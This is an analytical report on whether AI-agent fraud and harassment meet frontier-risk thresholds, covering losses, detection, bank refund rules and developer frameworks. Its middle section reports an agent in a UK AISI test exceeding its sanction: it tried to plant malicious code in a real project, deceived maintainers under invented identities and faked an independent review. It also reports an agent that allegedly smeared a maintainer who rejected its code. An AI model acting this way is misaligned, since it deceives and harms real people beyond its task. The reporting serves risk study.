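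Consultancies' forecasts don't establish how much fraud is due to AI. In 2024, Deloitte's Center for Financial Services predicted that generative AI could raise US fraud losses from $12.3 billion in 2023 to $40 billion by 2027. The starting figure is close to the total losses the FBI's complaint centre recorded in 2023, and Deloitte's predicted growth of 32% a year would have brought losses to about $21.4 billion by 2025. The FBI's actual total for 2025 was $20.9 billion. The forecast has therefore been close on total losses so far, but the FBI could link only a small part of them to AI. Even if losses reach $40 billion, that alone won't show that AI was responsible.

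### How large would the increase have to be?

Scammers would need about 14 million payments of $70 to make $1 billion. If 1% of targets paid, that would take 1.4 billion conversations, or roughly four for every person in the United States. The model time would cost only about $21 million at the price in Squire's experiment, but the scammers would also need enough accounts to reach the targets and receive the payments.

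Larger thefts require fewer victims to reach the same total. Reaching $1 billion takes 100,000 victims at $10,000 each, or 10,000 victims at $100,000 each. Reaching $100 billion would take 10 million victims at $10,000 each, equivalent to about 3% of the US population. Agents are therefore more likely to cause very large total losses by helping to run investment scams than by making small scams cheaper, especially if people still handle the final request for money.

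The table shows how much extra annual fraud AI would have to cause to reach each threshold, as a percentage of three estimates of existing losses. The $1 billion row uses the amount in California's law and OpenAI's newer framework, leaving aside their single-incident clauses for now. The $20 billion row stands for the Frontier Model Forum's "tens of billions". OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets its threshold at "hundreds of billions", which literally means at least $200 billion, but the table also includes $100 billion as a more generous reading.

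| Additional loss in one year | Online fraud reported to the FBI ($17.7 billion) | Griffin and Mei's worldwide flows ($27.8 billion) | Consumer Federation's US estimate ($148.2 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 6% | 4% | 0.7% |
| $20 billion | 113% | 72% | 13% |
| $100 billion | 565% | 360% | 67% |
| $200 billion | 1,130% | 719% | 135% |

AI could easily have caused an additional $1 billion in losses already. Reported US internet crime losses rose by about $4.3 billion from 2024 to 2025, and AI would need to have caused only about a quarter of that increase. But for AI to add $200 billion in losses, reported US online fraud would have to grow to about 12 times its present size, with AI causing all the growth. Even on the Consumer Federation's much larger estimate of current losses, the total would have to more than double.

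The official baseline probably makes the higher levels look harder to reach than they are, because it covers only reported losses in one country. OpenAI's definition of severe harm also doesn't specify a time period, so an extra $20 billion a year would add up to $200 billion after a decade. But adding up ten years of losses means assuming that banks, platforms and the public fail to adapt during that time.

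A developer's framework concerns the harm that its own model could enable, while the loss figures combine fraud involving every available model. If AI added $20 billion in fraud and criminals used ten similar models equally, each model would account for $2 billion. Withholding one might prevent much less than that, because its users could switch to the other nine.

### Why the total doesn't matter under a single-incident clause

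If each theft is a separate incident, only a single loss above $1 billion meets the threshold, however many smaller ones there are. If online fraud reported to the FBI grew tenfold and the average loss stayed at about $39,000, there would be about 4.5 million complaints and $177 billion in losses. The total could keep growing this way without the ordinary victim's loss approaching the threshold. Even a case like Arup's would have to be 39 times as large to qualify.

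The result changes if a whole campaign counts as one incident, as it arguably could under California's law when a single operator controls all the agents. But even an operation that is very large by the standards of fraud can fall well short of $1 billion. To reach that amount, the dating-app network, the best documented candidate, would have had to take an average of $40,000 from each of the 25,000 people its personas talked to in those two weeks.

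### Could many small harms become one event?

Ordinary fraud could lead to one very large event in several ways. Part of each has already happened, but the final step to catastrophic scale is still conjecture in every case.

Many agents could use one effective method at the same time. Shared control and shared tools already exist. One studio ran thousands of personas, and one Telegram bot served more than 10,000 users a month. The idea that such a system could take $1 billion before anyone responded is conjecture. If each network reached 25,000 new people every two weeks and took $10,000 from 1% of them, it would collect $2.5 million, so reaching $1 billion in two weeks would take 400 networks. Networks using the same method would also be easier to block together once someone recognized the pattern. If 400 independent gangs had bought the same tool, a court might well treat their frauds as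 400 separate incidents.

Agents could also impersonate a bank or government agency to huge numbers of people at once. The ordinary version of this scam is common. Digital Watch's *US FTC reveals record losses from imposter scams in 2025* puts that year's reported US losses at nearly $1 billion to business impersonators, with fake banks causing the largest share, and about $920 million to government impersonators. Callers often tell victims to move their money to "protect" it, and may take everything the victim has. To steal $1 billion in a day at $10,000 per victim, agents would have to persuade 100,000 people, which would take 10 million conversations if 1% paid, and nobody has documented anything close to this.

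A false warning could do more damage if it caused customers to withdraw money from a real bank. The attackers would not have to cash out, so they would not need accounts to receive the money. Withdrawals can happen fast enough, since depositors tried to take $42 billion out of Silicon Valley Bank in one day in March 2023. But they were reacting to real losses at the bank, and many had far more on deposit than insurance covered. It is conjecture that agents could start a similar run at a sound bank. Ordinary scammers would also have little reason to try, because the withdrawn money wouldn't go to them. A more likely attacker is someone who wants to cause disruption or has bet on the bank's share price falling. This threat is closer to the mass influence campaigns that companies already list under harmful manipulation.

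The third possibility is that people lose trust in a payment channel. If enough scams used instant bank transfers, customers might stop making them or banks might delay all of them. Honest users would then face harms such as slower payments and missed sales, which fraud statistics don't include. Bank transfers already account for the largest reported losses by payment method in the FTC's 2025 data, ahead of cryptocurrency, but the idea that agents could make a whole channel unusable is conjecture. The loss of trust would probably be gradual, which would make it hard to call a single incident. California's law also counts only property damage or loss, which may not include these harms. The EU's broader definition of systemic risk would fit them better.

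## Does harassment by AI agents pose the same problem as fraud?

Harassment, like most fraud, takes a lot of human labour, and AI agents can now do much of that work. But a harasser doesn't need to collect money, and a count of deaths or dollars misses most of the damage. The evidence is also more limited than for fraud, because people, not agents, ran the largest campaign described here, and in the two clearest cases involving agents, apparently nobody had told the agent to pressure anyone.

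### What an agent adds

A harasser has to learn about the target, open accounts, write messages and start again when platforms close the accounts. Many people with a grudge presumably get tired of this or never start. An AI agent can keep doing all of this for days.

The best-measured part of harassment by agents is researching the target. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) removed names, links and other direct identifiers from descriptions of 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum. An agent then searched the web to identify them. It named 226 correctly and 25 wrongly, at $1 to $4 per person. All 338 had openly linked their profiles to LinkedIn, so people who try to stay anonymous would be harder to find.

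Lermen and colleagues say a skilled investigator would also notice the clues, and that the main change is in cost. They mention stalking and doxxing (publishing someone's private details) as threats. At their prices, trying to identify 10,000 anonymous critics would cost $10,000 to $40,000, which is very little for a government. A stalker with one target gains less, since a person might do the same search in only a few hours.

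Agents can also imitate a crowd. The Indian Express article *Iran and China create first-of-their-kind autonomous AI influence campaigns* reports, mostly from unnamed officials and researchers, that hundreds of agents built on open-weight Chinese models set up networks of fake accounts on their own. The accounts in the Iranian campaign posed as ordinary Americans, tagged journalists and politicians in their comments, and attracted nearly 80,000 followers. These campaigns were meant to sway opinion, but someone could use the same setup to send a journalist hundreds of hostile messages without recruiting any supporters.

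Unlike fraudsters, harassers don't need mule accounts or launderers, so once an agent does the writing, the main obstacle left is the supply of social media accounts. But harassment appeals to a narrower group than scams, which can attract anyone who wants money. Harassers must already want to hurt or silence somebody, or be paid to do it. Cheaper labour may therefore increase harassment less than fraud, with most of the increase in harassment coming from people who have long lists of targets.

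### One target, many targets, or a stolen identity

In a campaign against one person, an agent can research the target, keep the harassment going and pose as many different people. Mass abuse, where thousands of people each receive a few threats or insults, is closer to fraud because it is limited by the time it takes to write to everyone.

Impersonation can also be the attack itself, as when a harasser opens a false account in a woman's name or makes sexual images of her. The Head Topics opinion piece *AI Harms Against Women Deepen Misogyny and Abuse Now* argues that alarm about rogue agents distracts from such abuse, which is already happening. It cites an Oxford Internet Institute report that found nearly 35,000 publicly downloadable variants of deepfake models. Of the variants the institute analysed, 96% targeted identifiable women.

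AI-generated sexual images are probably the weakest reason to add harassment to a *frontier* threat model, despite the harm they do. Making them requires an image generator, and specialised ones are already available. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), a study of cybercrime forums, found people selling such images as a service before changes to xAI's Grok in early 2026 made them easier to produce. The newest language model adds little to the ability to make these images, although an agent could collect photographs of the target and send the results to their family or employer.

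### A state campaign run by people

In February 2026, OpenAI reported that it had banned a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement. The user had mostly asked ChatGPT to polish status reports on "cyber special operations" against critics of the Chinese Communist Party. The status reports described thousands of fake accounts, more than 100 tactics and at least hundreds of staff, including 300 in the user's province.

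Operators claimed to have announced the death of the dissident Jie Lijian with a fake obituary and photographs of a gravestone, and Voice of America had reported such a rumour in 2023. They also claimed to have made dozens of accounts resembling that of another critic, Hui Bo, so that people searching for him would find the imitations. For a third target, they described using more than 50 fake accounts to post hostile comments, send images of terrorism by private message and file false complaints. According to the user, operators also acted offline, once posing as US immigration officials to warn a dissident that his or her public statements had broken the law.

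OpenAI matched some of these claims to online activity but couldn't verify all of them. The user also said that teams in the province had experimented with DeepSeek and Qwen models, and mentioned AI for profiling targets, translating and creating content. By the standard applied to fraud, this was AI-assisted harassment, since people chose the targets and ran the operations. But it shows there is demand. A government that pays hundreds of people to do this work, and already experiments with open-weight models, has an obvious reason to try agents.

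### Two cases that nobody ordered

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing AI models' hacking abilities in July 2026 when one of its agents began deceiving real people. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute tested seven models on two simulated computer networks, for 122 runs in total. It gave them open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions targeting real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Most of the 19 were part of one long effort by a single agent.

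That agent, which ran on Mythos 5, tried to add malicious code to a public software project that it apparently mistook for part of the exercise. It researched the project's maintainers, the people who decide which changes to accept, and created several false identities to win them over. According to AISI's technical report, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), the agent emailed both maintainers under invented names. When someone warned publicly that the code was malware, the agent denied it, then used a second account to post a supportive "review", timed to appear independent. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

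The messages hardly count as harassment, because they were meant to get the code approved, not to frighten anyone. But a harasser would use much the same methods. AISI says it never instructed the agent to deceive. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task without going beyond the rules, but AISI saw similar behaviour in runs with sound instructions. Willison found the attacks unsurprising, given the open internet access and missing filters. AISI can't say how far the agent understood that the people were real. The incident is therefore good evidence that a model can do this without being asked, but not a reliable guide to how often a publicly available one would.

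The other case happened outside a test. In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the charting software matplotlib, rejected a code change from an agent called MJ Rathbun because the project requires a human to take part in each contribution. Shambaugh recounts in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the agent then went through his past contributions, searched for personal information about him, and published an article attacking him. The article accused him of prejudice and insecurity and included some invented details. The agent later posted an apology.

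The article was published, but nobody has verified that the agent acted alone. The agent's operator came forward anonymously and claimed not to have ordered the attack or read it before publication. The operator had told the agent to respond to comments without asking first. Its written personality included "Don't stand down", but also an instruction not to be an asshole. In his follow-up, *The Operator Came Forward*, Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted autonomously, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an agent. His evidence for autonomy includes a 59-hour stretch of continuous activity and long, researched posts that appeared faster than a person could have written them. But he doesn't have full activity logs, and the operator could be lying. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated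 Quotes About AI Generated Article* calls Rathbun an "alleged" agent and notes that people had often posed as agents on Moltbook, a social network built for them.

Neither case fits a misuse threat model well, because such a model starts with an actor who wants to cause harm. AISI wanted test results, and Rathbun's operator, if truthful, wanted contributions to scientific software. Neither case quite fits loss of control either. AISI terminated its runs within an hour of the security alert, and none of the agents had tried to break out of the test environment. Rathbun's operator could have switched the agent off, but kept it running for six days after the article appeared. A smear also isn't among the crimes that OpenAI lists under loss of control. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, Schneier (2026) calls unsanctioned actions like those in AISI's test "genie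 behavior".

Whether this case counts as misuse affects which safeguards would help. Defences against misuse are designed to detect malicious users or requests, and this case may have involved neither. A developer would instead need to know how likely the model is to pressure people who obstruct its task. Shambaugh thinks the two dangers overlap, because an agent that starts a personal attack without being told to would be easy to steer into one deliberately. That is plausible, but it doesn't show that the attack would succeed. He called the attack on him ineffectual, but predicted that the same attack would work on "the right person".

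### Harm that deaths and dollars don't capture

Fraud statistics miss many victims, but they can at least measure some of the harm in money. Harassment harms people through fear and silence, and sometimes contributes to self-harm. Targets may have good reasons not to report it, especially if the harasser is a former partner or a government. There doesn't seem to be even a basic list of cases involving agents. In November 2026, the researcher J. Nathan Matias (2026) asked on social media whether anyone was collecting examples.

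The Chinese operations show how misleading easily available measures such as engagement can be. One status report recorded more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms. Fewer than 150 of those posts, about 0.3%, received more than 300 shares or comments, which is a dismal result for propaganda. But other reports claimed that dissidents had lost followers, posted less or given up entirely. OpenAI's *AI and the Future of Democratic Defense* argues that anyone who measures such operations by likes and retweets is "missing the point". A threat sent by private message can work even if only its target reads it.

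The better measures are less reliable. The claims about silenced dissidents came from people reporting on their own success, and several prominent targets were still active at the end of November 2025. Researchers could count the targets who close their accounts or leave public life, but some of them would have left anyway. It would be much harder to count the people who decided never to speak after seeing what happened to others.

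Supporters of including fraud can add up many small thefts and ask whether the total is severe, but this argument doesn't extend to harassment. California's law counts deaths, serious injuries and property losses, so a campaign that drove 10,000 journalists offline could still count as zero harm, even if the single-incident clause were dropped. The EU's definition of systemic risk fits harassment better because it includes effects on fundamental rights, but a company would still have to decide how much silencing is severe enough to count.

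Developers can at least test for harassment without estimating its harm in money. AgentHarm, a 2024 benchmark by Xander Davies and colleagues, contains 110 malicious tasks for agents in 11 categories, including harassment. It tests whether models refuse the tasks and whether agents can still complete them after their safeguards have failed. The results can show that a model will comply with requests to harass someone and is able to carry them out, but not how much harm would follow.

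### Would the law do a better job?

Critics of including harassment in frontier threat models can point out that the law already deals with it. Stalking, threats and blackmail are crimes in many countries, even when there is only one victim. The US Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. These laws apply without anyone having to forecast a catastrophe. Platforms can also act quickly. The Chinese operators of a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi reported that platforms removed almost 200 of their accounts in its first few days.

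This reply seems mostly right for sexual images. Rules for the sites that host the images and the people who sell them affect every generator, while a release threshold affects only one company's model.

In the Daily Caller News Foundation's *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data*, Schneier compares an agent's operator to a dog owner, who can't escape blame by saying that the dog went rogue. But operators are harder to hold responsible when nobody knows who they are. The agent Rathbun ran on its operator's own machine and switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything it did. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) lists harassment and blackmail among the harms that call for a way to trace agents. It proposes that an authority plant a distinctive marker, called a canary, in material the agent will read. Tracing an agent this way would presumably be much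 harder if it used an open-weight model on a private computer, where no outside company sees what it reads.

The law also offers little protection when the harasser is a foreign police force. In 2023, the US Department of Justice accused Chinese officers of a campaign to silence and threaten dissidents abroad, yet OpenAI found signs of similar operations continuing in late 2025. Harassers can also use platform rules against their target. The operators said they had provoked Hui Bo into arguing with abusive accounts, then filed thousands of complaints about his replies. OpenAI couldn't confirm that they had sent the complaints, but X had restricted his account.

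Harassment and blackmail laws usually require intent or knowledge, which is hard to prove if an operator gave an agent a harmless job and stopped paying attention. A civil claim for negligence or defamation might succeed, but only after the damage is done and only against someone the victim can identify. The developer can test beforehand whether a model invents people or attacks a critic when it meets an obstacle, and can train it not to.

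## How easily can agent-run fraud be detected and stopped?

Society finds out about fraud fairly reliably because most victims eventually notice that their money is gone. Stopping a particular scam is much harder, since somebody has to recognize it while it is still running. People who call fraud "detectable" may mean either that the public can see the problem or that defenders can catch an operation in time.

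Police, banks and consumer agencies already count fraud, so a large increase would probably show up in their figures within a year or two. Its exact size would be unclear because victims don't report all their losses. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* cites an FTC estimate that fraud may have cost US consumers as much as $195.9 billion in 2024, about 16 times what they reported. A doubling of fraud across a country would still be hard to miss, although a single gang can operate unnoticed for months.

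### Who can see what

Several organisations come into contact with a scam, but each sees only part of it.

| Observer | What it can see | What it usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Prompts, replies and patterns across its customers' accounts | Payments, and any work done with other models |
| Social media, dating or messaging platform | Profiles, adverts, who contacts whom, complaints | Conversations that have moved elsewhere, and the content of encrypted messages |
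| Telephone company | Numbers, and the volume of calls and texts | Chats inside apps, and payments |
| Bank or cryptocurrency exchange | The payment and the history of both accounts | The conversation that led to the payment |
| Victim | The whole conversation and the payment | Who is really on the other end, and the other victims |

*Victim as a Service* describes a 28-day exchange that shows how little of a scam each observer sees. A scammer on Truth Social complimented the posts of a language model posing as a 53-year-old software engineer. The scammer asked about his age and job, and on day 5, after about a dozen messages, suggested moving to WhatsApp or Telegram. On WhatsApp they chatted about meals, exercise and sleep. The scammer then shared a link to a bitcoin magazine, offered to teach him to invest, and on day 12 pressed him to install a trading app from outside the official store.

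Truth Social could have seen some small talk and a request to switch apps. WhatsApp encrypts its messages, so it could see that two accounts were in touch but not what they discussed. A bank would have learned nothing until money moved. Even someone reading every message would have found little evidence of a scam in the first week. This is why the content filters that Gressel and colleagues tested missed this kind of scam entirely.

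Banks also struggle to stop payments that victims make themselves. When a thief uses a stolen password, the bank can look for an unfamiliar device or an odd login time. As *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* points out, those signs look normal when the real customer makes the payment. The bank has to judge whether the payment is out of character or the recipient is suspicious, and then persuade the customer, who may trust the scammer more than the bank, not to send it.

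Victims have the most complete view of their own case but no other cases to compare it with. Scammers also try to stop them from asking anyone else. According to OpenAI, the fake law firms in the False Witness operation used ChatGPT to write bogus confidentiality agreements that would discourage victims from seeking help.

MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea* reports OpenAI's claim that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as others use it to run them. That is encouraging, but the figure comes from OpenAI's internal signals and counts uses, not money saved. One use by a scammer can also affect hundreds of people, while a worried target usually asks about a single message.

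### What volume gives away

Comparing many conversations can reveal signs of a scam that looks innocent in any one of them. The same photographs appear under different names, strangers receive the same life story, and unrelated people send money to the same account. An operation that uses agents to reach more people leaves more of these traces.

However, high message volume alone gives a model developer only weak evidence of fraud. The dating-app studio that Anthropic caught generated nearly two messages a second, day and night, for two weeks, but an honest companion app could do the same. The studio deceived people through the combination of its adverts and its instructions to the personas, so a developer that looked only at prompts would have missed the adverts.

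Scammers' office work can reveal more than their conversations. Staff in the Date Bait operation asked ChatGPT to write daily reports that listed each victim with an estimated "kill" value, the amount they hoped to take in the final extraction. OpenAI also found users who gave their occupation as "scammer" when asking for tax advice. A gang that replaced its staff with agents would have fewer employees to make such mistakes, but it would still have to write instructions for the agents.

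Victims' complaints become more useful as an operation grows. Suppose each victim has a 5% chance of complaining promptly. A scam with 100 victims then has a 99.4% chance of producing at least one prompt complaint. But if the gang spreads those 100 payments evenly over 20 accounts, each account has only a 23% chance of attracting one. The operation still produces about five prompt complaints, but possibly at five different banks, so somebody has to connect them to see the full operation.

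Banks often fail to make that connection. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), a study for the UK's payments regulator, found continuing problems with sharing data in real time. Sharing is worthwhile only when most firms take part, it costs smaller firms more relative to the benefit, and efforts to make it compulsory have stalled. Model developers, platforms and telephone companies would also have to share data before anyone could see a whole scam.

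### What account bans achieve

OpenAI, which prefers monitoring to pre-release testing for many manipulation risks, regularly bans scam networks. Its *Scam operations* (2025), for example, covers networks that probably operated from Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria. These cases show that a developer can find organised scammers among its users, but they are much weaker evidence about how quickly it finds them or how many it misses. OpenAI's account of Date Bait doesn't mention what first drew its investigators' attention, or how long the scammers had been using ChatGPT by then.

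A ban also removes only one tool. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a growing number of cases in which the people it banned appeared to be using several AI models, so each developer may see only a fragment of the operation. Refusals have the same limit. When the user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan the campaign against Sanae Takaichi, it refused, but the user's later status reports suggested that the campaign had gone ahead anyway.

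Bans are probably more useful when the developer shares what it has learned. A list of fake websites or payment accounts lets a bank or platform act against the parts of a scam that the developer can't reach.

### Using AI to expose payment accounts

Defenders can also use AI models to pose as victims. This is called scambaiting, and its main purpose now is to make scammers reveal where they want the money sent. *Send to which account?* (Siadati, Jafarian and Jafarikhah, 2025) evaluated a system that did this by email for five months, with a person checking each message before it went out. The system wrote to 2,638 addresses that scammers had used, and 48.7% replied. About half of the addresses that didn't reply had already stopped working, which suggests that scammers discard addresses quickly.

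In about 32% of the system's conversations, the scammer revealed sensitive details such as a mule account, which the company running the system passed to financial institutions and the authorities. Siadati and colleagues measured disclosures, not thefts prevented, and a disclosed account helps only if the bank acts before the scammer moves on. But the results come from real scammers, so they are better evidence than most work in this area. *The Imitation Game* (2025) reports a similar success on Telegram, where a system led by a language model engaged 53 providers of illicit services across 98 groups and learned about their prices and methods of evasion.

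Scammers could respond by using agents to screen out fake victims. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* models this contest as a game in which the scammer reassesses after each reply whether the target is genuine. If the scammer misjudges, they risk abandoning someone who would have paid or revealing a payment account to a fake victim. In simulations, scamming became unprofitable once fake victims made up a large enough share of targets. When both sides improved at the same pace, the defenders came out ahead.

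Those results depend on the model's baseline assumptions, including that scammers must pay to replace accounts once defenders report them. But the reasoning does show how fake victims can be useful against agents. Agents make wasted conversation almost free for scammers, but they don't do the same for replacing lost accounts.

Scambaiting could make small scams unprofitable, but it looks least promising against large investment scams. In the furniture scam, a scammer who keeps $42 per payment and succeeds with 1% of genuine targets earns about 42 cents per target before costs. Suppose 32% of fake victims get the scammer to reveal a payment account that costs $85 to replace. Each fake victim then costs the scammer about $27 on average, and the scam loses money once roughly 1.5% of targets are fake. The real figure would be higher, because several fake victims might expose the same account.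 For an investment scam that keeps $30,000 from one target in a thousand, fake victims would have to make up about half of all targets before the scam lost money.

### AI systems as bank guards

Banks that give AI agents access to customer accounts could make fraud easier if those agents are easy to deceive. *FraudBench* (Pai and Xian, 2026) tested four models as customer service agents that could move money, reset PINs and unfreeze cards at a simulated bank. A simulated caller tried 107 attacks, changing tactics when one failed. The best model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, resisted 64.5% of them, and the worst, gpt-oss-120b, resisted 49.5%.

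All four did worst on money mules, stopping only 5 of 36 attempts between them. When a scammer had manipulated a genuine customer into making a payment, they protected the customer in only 14 of 36 cases. Stopping many of the hardest attacks required remembering something from earlier in the conversation. For instance, a transfer between a customer's own accounts is normally fine, but not after the caller has admitted that the money is someone else's payroll.

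Pai and Xian call these results preliminary. They ran each attack once and included no honest customers, so they could not measure how many legitimate requests the same agents would have refused. A real bank would also have other checks behind the agent. Still, the weakness on mule accounts is worrying because the supply of accounts is one of the main limits on agent-run fraud.

Language models might do better as detectors that read transactions or messages in the background. *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (Gabani, 2026) reviewed 18 sources on fraud detection and investigation. None reported a clear time or dollar cost per decision. None measured calibration, which is whether a model that puts the chance of fraud at 90% is right about nine times in ten. A bank needs all three measurements to decide whether to let a model hold up an instant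 payment.

Such detectors may work even though public evidence is missing. Gabani notes that banks' own systems are poorly represented in published research and that companies have good reason not to give criminals the details. But without that evidence, a developer can't cite public research as proof that AI defences will keep up with AI fraud.

### What happened when banks had to pay

The best evidence that defenders can reduce fraud comes from the UK, which changed who bears the loss. Since October 2024, it has required banks and other payment firms to refund eligible victims of authorized push payment fraud, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving firms split the cost equally, which gave every firm a reason to look for money mules among its own customers.

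Frontier Economics estimates that the value of these scams fell by about 21%, or £73 million a year, compared with 2023. The rule applied to all firms at once, so there was no control group. But the five firms that had received the most fraud relative to their size cut their rates by 52% to 94%, while the five that had received the least cut theirs by at most 23%. Some of that difference may be fraud rates returning to normal after unusually bad years. Firms also told the evaluators that the prospect of paying refunds had driven their investment, so the rule probably caused a good part of the fall.

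Firms also refunded more of victims' losses after the change, 65% compared with 54% before. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) puts the share at 88% by value for claims covered by the rule. In the United States, a Senate investigation cited in *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* found that the three largest banks behind Zelle, an instant payment network, refunded victims of such scams only 12% of the time in 2023.

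Some of the fraud seems to have moved to payments to foreign accounts, which the UK rule doesn't cover. Losses on those payments rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. If the rule caused all of that increase, the £73 million reduction would shrink by more than half. The number of scam payments fell at first, then rose again in spring and summer 2025, mainly in low-value purchase and advance-fee scams. Cheap agents would be well suited to these scams, but nothing in the evaluation links the rise to AI.

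The rule also leaves out the online platforms and phone networks where most scams begin. About 69% of cases and 30% of losses start on online platforms, and another 12% of cases and 31% of losses start with calls and texts, according to figures Frontier Economics cites. In the Payment Systems Regulator's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme*, managing director David Geale called for "a step-change" by technology and telephone companies.

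### Learning from repeated harm

The UK's experience supports a serious argument for dealing with fraud after a model's release. Fraud consists of many separate losses, so defenders can learn how a scam works from the early ones, then close accounts, warn customers and change the rules before the total becomes catastrophic. A biological attack gives defenders no second chance, so a developer with limited time should focus its pre-release effort on preventing one.

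This argument works only if defenders act before too much money is lost and improve faster than criminals adapt. For example, a hypothetical network of agents that steals $2.5 million every two weeks would take $2.5 million if defenders shut it down after two weeks, but about $98 million if they needed 18 months.

Frontier Economics cites 18 months as a possible average for how long victims take to report an investment scam. The figure comes from 594 cases handled by Refundee, a firm that represents victims, so its clients may not be typical. But UK victims have only 13 months to notify their bank under the refund rule, so an average victim in that sample would miss the deadline. In a survey by the regulator, only half of the victims of authorized push payment scams had sought a refund.

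Learning also does little for people who have already paid. UK firms that sent the payments recovered money in only 28% of refundable claims, and only 16% of the total value of those claims. When a bank refunds the victim, it bears the loss and the criminal keeps the money.

Attackers also learn from repetition. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes operators who studied Facebook's recommendation and reporting systems, kept backup accounts, and separated their activities so that the platform wouldn't link them. They also planned to test different topics and formats on different audiences. These operators were spreading propaganda, but fraudsters have at least as much reason to do the same. A gang with agents could try several approaches on thousands of people and switch all its agents to the best one within a day, while a bank might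 need months to change its controls.

Fraud still differs from a pandemic in that defenders get another chance, and the UK made good use of one. But the public had known about these scams for years before the refund rule took effect, so visible harm alone evidently doesn't produce a quick response. The chance to learn from harm is a good reason to rely on defences after release only where somebody has the information, the authority and a financial reason to act.

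### Open-weight models and a developer's leverage

A gang that runs an open-weight model on its own computers escapes monitoring and bans. It can also remove the model's safeguards, and nobody can withdraw its copy.

How much this matters depends partly on how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. The research organisation Epoch AI put the average lag at about three months in October 2025, and the UK AI Security Institute put it at four to eight months in December. Both are estimates of general ability, and the gap shifts with each major release. If these estimates are roughly right, a company that withheld a model because of fraud would delay criminals' access to similar abilities by less than a year, and by even less if another company released a comparable model.

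The delay may be worth nothing for simple scams like the one in Squire's experiment, because open-weight models can already run them. A developer has more influence over abilities that open-weight models still lack. If a new closed model could reliably talk victims through the final, largest payment in an investment scam, a few months' lead over open-weight models would give banks and platforms some time to prepare.

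Some criminals still use monitored services when they could use open-weight models. The Date Bait and False Witness scammers used ChatGPT, as did the Chinese influence operators, who reached it through VPNs even though China's strategy for such operations emphasizes running Chinese open-weight models locally. OpenAI couldn't determine why the operators chose ChatGPT. Convenience and quality are plausible reasons, and as long as monitored services keep those advantages, monitoring will keep catching some gangs, though nobody knows what share.

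Switching models hides a fraud gang from the developer, but the gang still needs profiles, phone numbers and somewhere to receive money. Platforms, telephone companies and banks can look for these regardless of which model wrote the messages.

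## Do fraud and harassment meet the tests for inclusion?

Agent-run fraud meets some of OpenAI's five criteria fairly easily, but at today's scale it is probably not severe enough. Only a sudden, coordinated attack would clearly count as instantaneous. Harassment can cause lasting harm, but it fits OpenAI's measures of severity even less well than fraud does.

OpenAI has never explained how well fraud meets each criterion. This section therefore reconstructs the arguments on both sides from OpenAI's wording and the evidence about scams, except where it attributes them to a named company or writer.

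Meta uses four almost identical criteria and still includes scams. Its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which replaced its first framework in April 2026, lists large financial losses from "scaled long form fraud, extortion, and scams" as a catastrophic outcome. The earlier version (Meta, 2025) covered only models that could automate a whole scam for much less than criminals charge each other for such services. The new version also covers models that substantially help scammers expand, for example by automating the choice of victims, the messages or the movement of money.

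### Plausible

To pass, fraud needs a causal path from frontier AI to severe harm, not just to somewhat more crime. The obvious path is that labour no longer limits how many people criminals can target, so they use agents to contact people they used to ignore, and losses grow faster than banks and platforms can respond. The early steps already have some support, since agents can hold conversations cheaply and one studio's agents talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks.

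A critic can reply that conversation alone doesn't complete a scam, because scammers still need accounts and a way to cash out afterward. Research that Meta commissioned from Charlemagne Labs, described in Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, supports this. The firm studied the economics of several types of scam, including romance baiting, and found that AI could help criminals most with work outside the conversation, such as hacking and researching targets. A model that is only better at conversation may therefore help scammers less than one would expect.

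But the same finding points to a more worrying path. Meta describes an agent that runs tens of thousands of realistic accounts and gets past identity checks, and another that launders money with little human help. Such agents would remove the obstacles that remain once conversation takes little effort. No known operation has agents like these, but the Frontier Model Forum accepts unlikely paths if they are credible, so fraud probably passes its test.

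### Measurable

Developers can already test some of the relevant abilities. In the Charlemagne Labs test that Meta used, a model has up to five turns to persuade a sceptical simulated victim to take an action such as clicking a link or installing software. The test has 852 scenarios covering seven types of scam. Another model scores the attacker on how believable and consistent it is, and on how long it stays plausible. Muse Spark scored 57.3 out of 100, while four open-weight models scored between 41.2 and 54.0.

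However, OpenAI wants tests that "closely track" the potential for severe harm. A five-turn test can't reproduce weeks of romance baiting, and a believable story doesn't always persuade a victim to pay. Nobody knows what score would correspond to billions of dollars in losses. For hacking, Meta moves a model on to harder tests if it solves 75% of any category of simple challenges within ten attempts. For scams, Meta promises to set thresholds for the abilities it identifies as bottlenecks, but gives no figure.

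*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that a threshold should be specific enough for different evaluators with the same resources to reach the same verdict. Fraud tests do not yet meet this standard. In the Shanghai simulations, the same model's success rate varied widely depending on which model played the victims.

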